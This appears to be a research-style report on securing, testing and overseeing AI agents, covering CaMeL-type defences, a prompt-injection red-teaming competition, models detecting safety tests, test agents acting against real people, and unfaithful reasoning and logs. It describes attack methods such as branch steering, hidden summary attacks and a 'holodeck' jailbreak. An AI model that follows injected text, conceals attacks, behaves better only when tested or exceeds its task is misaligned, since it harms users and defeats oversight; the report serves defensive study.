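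The loss may not be inherent in the approach. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that also tracks labels but lets the program explicitly declare a particular untrusted value acceptable, which they call endorsement. With enforcement always on, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a certain file asked for, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the agent would have refused the payment, but it would also have refused to pay a genuine bill.

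Tracking sources cannot solve the problem when the user has asked the agent to obey a file. The same problem arises when a consumer forwards a travel agency's invoice to a booking agent and writes "pay this". The agent would have to judge whether the invoice looks suspicious, and because a model makes that judgement, it brings back the uncertainty that the architecture was supposed to remove.

### Where the guarantee stops

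CaMeL's guarantee also weakens when an agent works through a screen. The tools in AgentDojo have clear meanings, such as sending an email to a given address. An agent that operates a browser mostly clicks on points of the screen, and a click at the same point might accept cookies or buy a ticket. This makes policies about where data may go hard to apply. The planning model also cannot see the screen, so its plan must cover whatever might appear there.

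Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless adapted the design to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a fallback for each likely surprise, and the average plan grew from about 5 tool calls in AgentDojo to 41. On a test of everyday computer tasks, this version kept at most 57 percent of the performance of unrestricted frontier models. Attackers could no longer add actions, but they could influence which planned actions the agent took, an attack the paper calls branch steering. For example, a sensible plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake notice inside an advertisement, the quarantined model identified it as real, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Meta's Muse works through a browser, so consumer agents of its type would face this harder version of the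 problem.

Agents that delegate to other agents create a different vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent read the database and the second summarised the result, and neither changed its plan. The second agent then included the summary in its message to the third, which handled notifications. The third agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of such agents has this flaw if even one tool returns untrusted data. In their fix, which resembles the one for SQL injection, an agent sends instructions and outside data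 through separate channels, and the interpreter enforces the separation. No attack in their tests succeeded against this version, and its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of ordinary CaMeL.

The labels can also fail. Garby and colleagues found that a program could reveal whether a bank balance exceeded some threshold by skipping an instruction, because CaMeL relabelled only the values that a program changed. They also found that CaMeL's label tracking does not cover its routine for retrying failed programs, so each refusal leaks a little information and enough retries could leak an entire secret. To rule out such errors, they wrote their own interpreter and a computer-checked proof that it tracks labels correctly. The proof still relies on a developer to label each source properly and put checks on the tools that matter.

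CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies just before the call runs. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check the whole program before it starts, which allows rules about the order of calls. A travel company could forbid any plan that pays for a hotel before booking a flight. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces an example of the violation, and the planning model tries again. Because the checker handles loops conservatively, it rejects some safe plans.

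A company that wanted to use CaMeL would have further work to do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the original as an academic prototype and identifies gaps in it, including that it trusts whatever the user's first request contains and that planted text could distort the final answer to the user.

### What a regulator could require

A regulator could require an agent's architecture to have a specific property. For the booking agent, the rule might be that text from anyone other than the user must be unable to add an action to the agent's plan. An inspector could check much of this by examining the scaffold, and the finding would still hold if a provider like OpenAI switched the model behind the product. For some designs, the inspector could also examine a proof. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that one labelled two-model plan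 remains secure however the quarantined model behaves. The proof covers only that plan, and it depends on what an attacker can observe. Private notes can leak if the attacker sees the full contents of refused requests, but the name of the refused tool reveals nothing about them.

The agents now on sale would struggle to meet such a rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for particular applications, and a general assistant that reads a page and then decides what to do next would fail the test. The rule would also leave many attacks possible. CaMeL without any policies satisfies it, yet planted text could still change the address a document is sent to. Extending the rule to cover data as well as actions would bring the losses that Garby and colleagues measured.

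A regulator could instead set a maximum failure rate, such as one successful injection in 10,000 attempts, and leave the design to the provider. This suits agents that work through a screen, where no known architecture closes every gap. But the measured rate depends on which attacks the tester tries and how many. Garby and colleagues calculate that resisting every attack across 47 test cases is consistent with a true resistance rate of only 92.4 percent. A provider could also reach a failure rate of zero by selling an agent that does very little. When *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL running on one model, the agent resisted the attack but usually gathered the information it needed and then stopped before finishing the job. *MetaPermit* therefore reports how often the agent both resists the attack and completes the user's task, and a regulator would need that figure as well.

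Combining the two rules looks better than using either alone. Because payments and the release of private data go through tools with clear meanings, a regulator could reasonably require an architectural property for those actions. For false prices, fake cookie notices and documents the user has told the agent to obey, no one can currently offer more than a measured rate.

Any such rule also has to specify what the attacker can write to and what they know, because "secure against prompt injection" means little otherwise. Foerster and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can plant content in web pages, knows the task and the tools, and can roughly predict the plan, but cannot touch the planning model.

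NIST is working on a shared vocabulary for these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published on 9 November, classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, according to NIST (2026). Its keywords include four kinds of attack: abuse, data poisoning, evasion and privacy breach. In the ordinary sense of those words, all four could start from the Lisbon hotel's page. Steering the agent to the suite is abuse, and drawing the user's emails into the comments field is a privacy breach. Rewording the hidden line until a filter misses it is evasion. If a provider later trained a model on the page, the same line could become data poisoning. That happens before the agent is in use, and separating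 the planner from the reader would not address it.

The draft covers mitigating attacks and managing their consequences, so a rule based on it could require a provider to explain what happens after an injection succeeds. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. It intends the document to inform later standards and guides, and those or legislation would have to set any required property or maximum failure rate.

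## What a test of an agent can show

A rule that caps an agent's failure rate needs a test that can measure that rate. Wobbrock argues that testers can check most software adequately because they can list its possible states and try each one. An agent that changes with use has too many states to test this way.

### The state-count argument

Wobbrock imagined an agent that adapts once an hour by choosing between two alternatives. After one hour it could be in either of two states, after two hours in any of four, and after a day in any of 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. A tester who spent one second on each state would need 194 days to try them all. Testing all the states the agent could reach after two days would take nearly nine million years at the same rate.

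The agent's surroundings further limit what a test can show. A program that travels a network can encounter as many environments as people can connect to that network, and those environments change during testing.

The figure of 2²⁴ assumes that every sequence of choices leaves the agent in a different state. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary programs have too many states to test individually as well. A word processor with 24 on-off settings has the same 16,777,216 combinations, and nobody tries them all. Instead, testers look for groups of cases that the program handles in the same way. The booking agent's spending check compares each price with 600 euros, so a tester who tries 599, 600 and 601 and reads the few lines of code has good reason to trust the check at 150 or 4,000.

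Nobody knows how to group cases like this for a language model. A model might read a hundred conference emails correctly and then book a trip for November because the next email gave 11 March as "11/3". The tester could not have learned from the code that the date format mattered. The lack of a way to group cases seems a greater obstacle than the number of states.

Wobbrock suggested several ways to gain as much confidence in an agent as possible. Developers could run agents on a network of virtual machines, where any damage would stay inside the simulation. During trials, an agent could propose actions without being able to carry them out. Designers could reuse patterns that many others had already tested, as programmers do with standard ways of storing data. For an agent that adapts, he thought the best a designer could do was examine the code and argue that it was correct, for instance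 with an inductive proof.

He also noticed that a tester can't test an agent's autonomy by ordering it to do something. The tester has to arrange the surroundings and wait to see what the agent does unprompted. If the booking agent then picks a flight on the 10th instead of the 11th, it may have misread the date, or it may have left a day's margin because the last flight on the 11th is often late. The tester cannot always tell an error from a sensible choice that nobody foresaw.

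### How developers test agents now

Most current tests avoid that problem by fixing in advance what counts as success. A task benchmark is a set of tasks, each with an automatic check of the result. For a booking agent, a task might consist of an invented mailbox, copies of some travel sites and a user's request. After the run, a program checks whether the airline's records contain the right flight. The agent's score is the share of tasks it completes, and developers can compare agents by running them on the same set. Once the tasks are public, however, they may end up in providers' training data, and newer models' scores then overstate their ability.

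One run of each task is not enough, because most models generate text partly at random and the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Testers can repeat each task and measure how often the agent succeeds in every run. An agent that completes a booking in 90 percent of runs will complete eight in a row only 43 percent of the time, if the runs are independent. The second figure is more useful to someone who books eight trips a year.

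Security benchmarks add an attacker to the test. AgentDojo plants instructions in the emails and files that an agent reads, then checks whether the agent finished its user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentDojo with similar benchmarks and notes that it does not cover coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and does not check whether an agent hides the attack from its user. It is also not regularly updated, which matters because attackers have easily got past defences that had stopped every older attack in tests.

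In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail and change their approach as they learn. This finds weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. If a red team finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the team may have lacked time or skill.

In a staged release, a provider gives the agent to a few users, watches what happens, and then lets in more. The agent does real tasks on real websites, so any harm it causes is also real. Small first stages also miss rare failures. If the booking agent makes a costly mistake once in 10,000 trips, there is a 90 percent chance that a first stage of 1,000 trips will not include one. Criminals have little reason to attack a product with few users, so some of the worst failures may appear only after the provider has released it to everyone.

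### A competition to hijack agents

Dziemian and colleagues organised a public red-teaming competition to test how well agents resist prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), NIST's AI centre and several model makers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. Excluding duplicates and a small opening round, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded (3.2 percent), including at least one against every model.

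Each participant saw a conversation between a user and an agent, with a gap in one item that the agent was about to read, such as an email, a file or a web page. The participant filled the gap with text meant to cause a particular harmful action. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent mail. The participant wrote the body of a marketing email that had to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In other scenarios, agents operated booking systems by mouse and keyboard, and the participant's text appeared in an advertisement or sidebar.

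In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it passed two judges. The first was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The second scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it hid the attack. In the email scenario, the user of a hijacked agent would have read an ordinary summary and missed the deadline.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
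| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

These were the most and least resistant models. For all 13, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If the participants had been working through a short list of weaknesses, successes would probably have become rarer towards the end.

Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation (−0.31) between how often attacks on a model succeeded and the model's score on a test of difficult science questions. With so few models, the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. A buyer therefore can't assume that the agent with the best task scores is also the safest.

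The percentages do not carry over to everyday use. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attackers who adjust their text after seeing the agent's reply, and for most of the models they switched off the step-by-step reasoning that might have helped. The models also date from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has since been held several more times, most recently in August, and a three-week contest with large prizes now covers complete agents as companies run them.

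### From clean runs to failure rates

Suppose a provider runs the booking agent 1,000 times and never sees a wrong payment. The agent may still make one in the next run. If it fails in a share p of its uses, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which n clean runs would occur only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

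| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If an agent completes 1,000 runs without a failure, its true failure rate may be far below 0.3 percent, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 3,000 wrong payments in a million uses. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n. At ten minutes a run, three million runs would take one copy of the agent 57 years, or a thousand copies three weeks. A large provider could afford that, but would have more trouble inventing three million different trips.

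The same formula applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If an attack works 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 300 tries it is 95 percent. An attacker who emails the text to 300 people who use booking agents will very probably rob at least one of them, although each person's risk is 1 percent.

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but an agent's runs seldom are. The provider's 1,000 runs might cover 50 trips, with 20 runs of each. If the agent's failures depend mostly on the trip, for instance because it misreads a certain date format every time, the provider has in effect tested only 50 cases. The upper bound is then about 6 percent of trips instead of 0.3 percent.

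Attacks cluster in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues reran some of the successful attacks against the models they had beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has found one good attack on Claude Opus 4.5 might therefore expect it to work about half the time, although the average attempt in the competition succeeded once in 200. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that told the agent it was in a simulation like the "holodeck" of *Star Trek* and gave it a fake control panel. These worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

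The precision of results from an attack competition can mislead. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82 percent against agents that use tools, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96. The interval is so narrow that it appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent. But a few skilled people had a large influence on the totals, so a competition with different participants could have produced a rate well outside that interval.

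The runs in a test may also differ from the agent's later work. Anthropic's vending-machine agent did much better in the company's offices than at the Wall Street Journal. Even careful realism can affect test results in unexpected ways. The organisers of the competition built their coding scenarios partly from transcripts of real coding sessions, and attacks succeeded least often in those scenarios, at 2.51 percent. They suggest that the transcripts may look more like the data that providers use in safety training. If so, the measured rate reflected the models' familiarity with such material as well as their resistance to attacks.

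An average over typical cases is the wrong figure to use when an attacker can choose the cases. If only one hotel page in 100,000 contained wording that could take over the booking agent, a random sample of pages would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found the wording could put it on a thousand pages the next day.

### Agents that suspect a test

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often detect when they are in a test. This conflicts with Wobbrock's claim that an agent on a virtual machine cannot detect that the machine is simulated, because it cannot see anything outside it.

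A model may recognize a likely test from the contents of the virtual machine alone, such as a mailbox with only twelve emails, a hotel with no reviews, or an unguarded password that turns up just when stealing it would be useful. If recognizing a likely test makes the model behave better than it would for a customer, the measured failure rate is too low. More runs do not correct this error, because they still measure how the model behaves when it recognizes a likely test.

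AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. It adds that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, which provides evidence from outside staged tests. The scaffold's checks do not depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested, so a spending check that refuses a payment of 4,000 euros in a test will also refuse it in use.

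Realistic tests can do damage. Wobbrock considered virtual machines a safe way to observe agents, and a sealed one largely is, but testers often want the agent connected to the outside. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind. By October it had tightened the controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran, and it could resume most of the work. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

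The tester of a booking agent faces a milder version of this choice. The agent can't buy anything by mistake on copies of airline sites, but the copies may lack the pop-ups, sold-out fares and crashes of the originals. It can spend real money on the originals. The tester could let it browse the real sites and stop it at the payment page, which is Wobbrock's idea of proposing without acting. Such a test would catch the agent choosing a ticket for the wrong month, but wouldn't show what it does when the airline declines the card, or whether it pays twice when the confirmation page fails to load.

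### Testing again after an update

A test covers one version of an agent, and almost every part of an agent can change: the model, its standing instructions, the tools, its memory of the user and the websites it visits. OpenAI's Dots have used several models since November, so a test with one of those models is weak evidence of how a Dot will handle an errand with another.

Changing an agent's model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and tried them on others. They worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On the model Kimi K2, they worked 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning on and 35 percent with it off. A provider might change such a setting to save money without thinking of the result as a new product that needs a new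 test.

Repeating last year's tests will catch some faults that an update brings back, but it can give a false impression of security. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 collected from Opus worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that beat older, weaker models may therefore reveal very little about a newer one, so somebody has to look for new attacks each time.

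Detecting a small change for the worse takes many test runs. Suppose an update doubles the booking agent's rate of wrong bookings from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. The provider needs about 23,500 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testers are already short of time and computing power, and some told Axios that they now get far less time to study a model before its release. The same difficulty affects any legally required test that a product passes once, before sale.

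Real use offers the largest supply of runs. A provider whose agent books half a million trips a month could assign 5 percent of them to the new version and have 25,000 runs within the month. This amounts to testing on customers, and it works only for failures that somebody reports. People complain about a ticket for the wrong month, but they are less likely to complain about an attack that the agent's summary has hidden from them.

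### Proofs about the scaffold

Formal verification, the modern form of arguing from the code, avoids the limits of sampling. It produces a proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, written so that another program can check each step. For the booking agent's spending limit, an inductive proof could go like this:

1. The scaffold keeps a running total of what the agent has spent, which starts at zero.
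2. Before each payment, the scaffold adds the price to the total, and it refuses the payment if the sum exceeds 600 euros.
3. If the total was no more than 600 before a request, it is therefore no more than 600 afterwards, whether the scaffold pays or refuses.
4. Since the total starts below 600, it can never exceed 600, however many payments the model requests and in whatever order.

The four steps of the proof cover more cases than any number of test runs could, but they also assume that the scaffold finishes one payment before it considers the next. If it handles two at once, both checks may read a total of 300 euros and allow a payment of 250, so the user pays 800 in all. Programmers call this a race condition. The proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a different program from the one in use.

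Scaffolds do contain such errors. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The exercise led to 16 sets of corrections for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the code is correct. They argue that, because AI can now write proofs easily, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

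Formal verification used to take experts years, so it was practical for few projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents work with the company Theorem that changes this. The researchers began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned tests of 123 open-source libraries into proofs and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs built from these libraries, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. Wobbrock saw the enormous number of cases as the main obstacle to testing, but a proof can cover them all when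 the code treats them in regular ways.

The work took a few weeks. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. The proofs do depend on a description of the computer, here a RISC-V processor running a simplified Linux, with each program doing one thing at a time. They also don't rule out other kinds of bugs in the libraries, such as giving a wrong answer without crashing.

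In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, went beyond the absence of crashes and proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging service Signal, including that the two parties to a conversation can authenticate each other. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which a computer can check. They rely on about 26,000 lines that specify what the software should do and describe how the processor behaves. People have to judge whether those lines are right, but an inspector could at least read that many.

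Suppose the booking agent opens PDF invoices with a library that has been proved not to crash, on a computer that matches the proof's assumptions. A malformed file cannot exploit a memory error in the parts of the library that the proof covers. But a well-formed invoice that contains the sentence "book the suite instead" will still pass through the library correctly and reach the model.

No comparable proof exists for the model. A proof needs an exact statement of the desired property, and nobody can write "books the trip its user meant" in a form that a computer could check. Large models also consist of billions of learned numbers, without the separate, readable steps that the spending-limit proof relied on. Designers can instead assume that the model might output anything and prove what the scaffold will do in response, as they can with a system like CaMeL. Such a proof can guarantee that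 the booking agent never spends more than 600 euros, but the provider still has to run the agent and count how often it buys a ticket for April when its user meant March.

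## Making an agent's actions understandable to its user

A provider's tests may show how often a booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong month, but they cannot identify the customer who has just received one. If that customer can tell what the agent has done, they could catch the mistake, because they know which month they meant. Making the agent's actions clear to them is a large part of what Wobbrock meant by considering the user, the last of his three design solutions.

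### Four meanings of transparency

People who want agents to be "transparent" may mean at least four things. Suppose the agent buys a flight for 11 April instead of 11 March because it took the date from an email about a follow-up workshop. The user might catch this in several ways:

- They may know what the agent can do. If they have learned that it can buy non-refundable tickets and sometimes mixes up events in a crowded mailbox, they might type in the dates themselves. This knowledge helps before the task starts, but it cannot reveal that a particular booking has gone wrong.
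- They may see what the agent is doing. A live view of its browser would show "11 April" in the airline's date box, and someone watching could step in before the payment. Someone asleep or at work could not.
- They may learn why the agent did something. If it explains that it chose the 11th because the event opens on 12 April, the user will spot the mix-up and realise that the hotel dates are wrong too.
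- They may check the record afterwards. A log of the emails opened, the searches made and the ticket bought lets the user find the mistake the next morning. The provider or a court can use it as well. By then, however, the agent has spent the money.

An agent can offer any of these without the others, so a rule that simply requires transparency lets the provider choose the cheapest.

### What designers wanted in the 1990s

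Wobbrock thought that designers worried too much about getting an agent to "do the right thing" and too little about whether its user could follow what it did. People like interfaces they can predict. A user expects a button with a picture of a diskette to save a file and would be startled if it deleted one. Similarly, an agent's appearance and manner should match its abilities. He cited Brenda Laurel, a writer on interface design, who thought that agents should be more predictable than real people.

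An agent that learns from its user is harder to predict. Wobbrock proposed gradual learning, in which the agent makes many small changes instead of a few drastic ones, so that the user can see a trend. For example, a mail agent that detects its user deleting newsletters would start by deleting only one newsletter. Heckman and Wobbrock added that designers should, if necessary, slow an agent down to a speed at which people can supervise it. Keeping changes gradual is harder now that a provider can switch the model behind an agent overnight, which may change many of the agent's behaviors at once.

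Wobbrock also wanted the agent to give its user a report of the actions it performed, the adaptations it made, the servers it visited, the processes it ran and the data it gathered. A booking agent's report might list the airline sites it searched, the emails it opened, the payment it made, and a new note in its memory that the user prefers aisle seats. The user could then accept, reject or edit what the agent had done.

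### Stockbroker Stanley

Heckman and Wobbrock invented a character called Stockbroker Stanley to show how an agent's appearance could mislead people. Stanley is the on-screen host of a set of financial programs. He has an honest face and a fine suit, makes conversation, predicts the stock market and can buy shares on request. His advice is abysmal, and thousands of people who take it seriously lose a great deal of money. Heckman and Wobbrock thought the figure itself might count in law as a misrepresentation of the agent's competence.

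Some evidence supported the worry. Wobbrock drew on experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University, who found that people respond to characters on a screen much as they respond to other people. A character that claimed to be a specialist also seemed more competent. But a human-like figure can also help users. Laurel argued that a character with clear traits makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict. Wobbrock concluded that designers should keep such figures simple, since people enjoy even stick figures, and should test them to find out what users wrongly expect.

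An agent can now raise this problem without a face, because a language model can write "I've found the best flight for your conference" just as fluently when the flight is in the wrong month. This fluency may well make an agent seem more competent than it is, as Stanley's suit did, but Reeves and Nass's experiments are too old to show how strong the effect is with language models.

### Six interface patterns

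Lawmakers could turn some of this advice into rules about what users see on the screen. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that the law already regulates interfaces elsewhere, for example by requiring marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button. A rule about the interface can also force changes to the underlying system. For instance, if a rule requires providers to let users edit an agent's memory, providers must store that memory in a form people can edit.

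The researchers examined 22 agentic systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects to find features worth regulating. Each system had to be publicly available or documented in detail publicly, be interactive, work in several steps, and use tools or take actions. The sample included ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Manus, and six of the 22 were for coding. Three of the researchers divided up the analysis. They read papers, watched demonstrations, and tried the systems where they could. They took screenshots of features, labelled them on a shared board, and grouped those that served similar purposes. They derived six design patterns from these groups.

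| Pattern | What the user gets | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step account, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not match the real process, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Control transfer | A way to interrupt the agent or take over | Some actions may already be under way |
| Watch mode | Required supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent also captures less information | People may watch without paying attention |
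| Custom rules | Conditions the user sets, such as when the agent must ask | Rules can be ambiguous, or can switch off safeguards |
| Editable memory | A view of what the agent has stored, which the user can correct or delete | Providers may hide it deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in a sandbox, and information on whether the sandbox is intact | Poor measurements could make a broken sandbox look healthy |

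Most of these patterns make a product easier to use, so companies already have reasons to adopt them. Feng and colleagues still want rules, because a company might later remove a feature for convenience, because of market pressure, or because a version without it did better in a customer trial. They suggest that regulators start with the patterns developers have the least reason to adopt. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, but few show the state of its sandbox, so rules on sandbox information should come first.

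Feng and colleagues call their six patterns a starting point and expect others to emerge. They sampled only publicly available systems, partly because they could not have analysed others rigorously. They did not measure how the patterns affect users. They recommend testing these effects before regulating, because interface rules can backfire, and they want evaluators to check that a required feature works as expected.

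Their order of priority makes sense for features that the market will not supply, but it ignores how much harm each feature prevents. If the booking agent runs on its provider's computer, a user can do little with a warning about the sandbox, whereas a clear view of the dates might save them the price of a ticket. Developers' voluntary efforts are also patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public information about 30 prominent agents, found that ten provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed only summarised reasoning, and twelve either did not let users monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached a limit.

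### Whether people notice mistakes

Even a detailed view of an agent's work is useful only if people can find mistakes in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

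In the first study, participants used the agent for errands such as ordering a pizza and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth pass and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the display wordy and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

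The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The three designs were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a tidy account of the steps can reassure people when it shouldn't.

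For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full display and linked each item to the relevant step. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent compared with 73. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this rise. A tick appeared whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if it had not.

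Users also had high confidence in faulty work in a larger experiment with a coding agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

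In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks, but often they only reran the example supplied or asked the agent to look over its own code. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have exposed the defect, but somebody had to think of that test. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found a similar habit among developers, who use passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

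In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programming skill helped people fix hidden defects, but experience with agents did not. Beginners in programming fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Seeing a visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

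These were small studies of technology workers and people who could program. A traveller may be better at spotting a ticket for the wrong month, since reading a date takes no expertise, and worse at spotting a fare that excludes luggage. The studies also measured whether people noticed mistakes after the fact. Testing predictability in Wobbrock's sense would require an experiment in which people say what an agent will do next and researchers count how often they are right.

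### Stated reasons and real causes

An agent's explanation of its choice might help users decide what to check. The main objection to relying on the explanation is that it may have little to do with what caused the choice. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this text can be persuasive even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer.

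A planted hint can test whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer. Testers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the problem as a shortcut, in which some of what matters in the question affects the answer directly instead of through the written reasoning. The written steps may then be enough to justify the answer even though the model did not use them to reach it.

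An agent's written reasoning often seems to leave out what influenced its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. The figure applies to older models and one kind of test, and how much the written reasoning matters also depends on the difficulty of the task.

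The hotel page with the hidden line is a planted hint of this kind. Suppose the booking agent reads the line, books the suite, and explains that the suite has a desk where the user can prepare for the conference. The explanation is plausible and perhaps true of the room, so the user has no reason to suspect the page. The provider could test whether the line influenced the booking by deleting it and running the task again several times. If the agent then usually books the standard room, the line was probably the cause.

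An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately reflect why the agent acted. If the agent wrongly gives 12 April as the date of the conference, the user can correct it, whether or not the date led to the purchase. But an explanation without errors is weak evidence that the agent made no mistakes.

### Logs and the agent's own reports

A log of actions avoids this objection because it does not depend on the model's stated reasons. The scaffold carries out every tool request, so it can record the time, the request and the result without involving the model. In the hotel example, the log would show that the agent fetched the page and then paid 350 euros for a suite, whatever explanation the model gave. The log would not show why the agent chose the suite, but if it included a copy of the page, an investigator could find the hidden line and test its effect.

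The log has to record results as well as requests. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Even an accurate record of clicks could mislead a user like this, because a click on "add to cart" may fail. A scaffold can reduce the problem by checking the cart on the shop's page before recording items as added.

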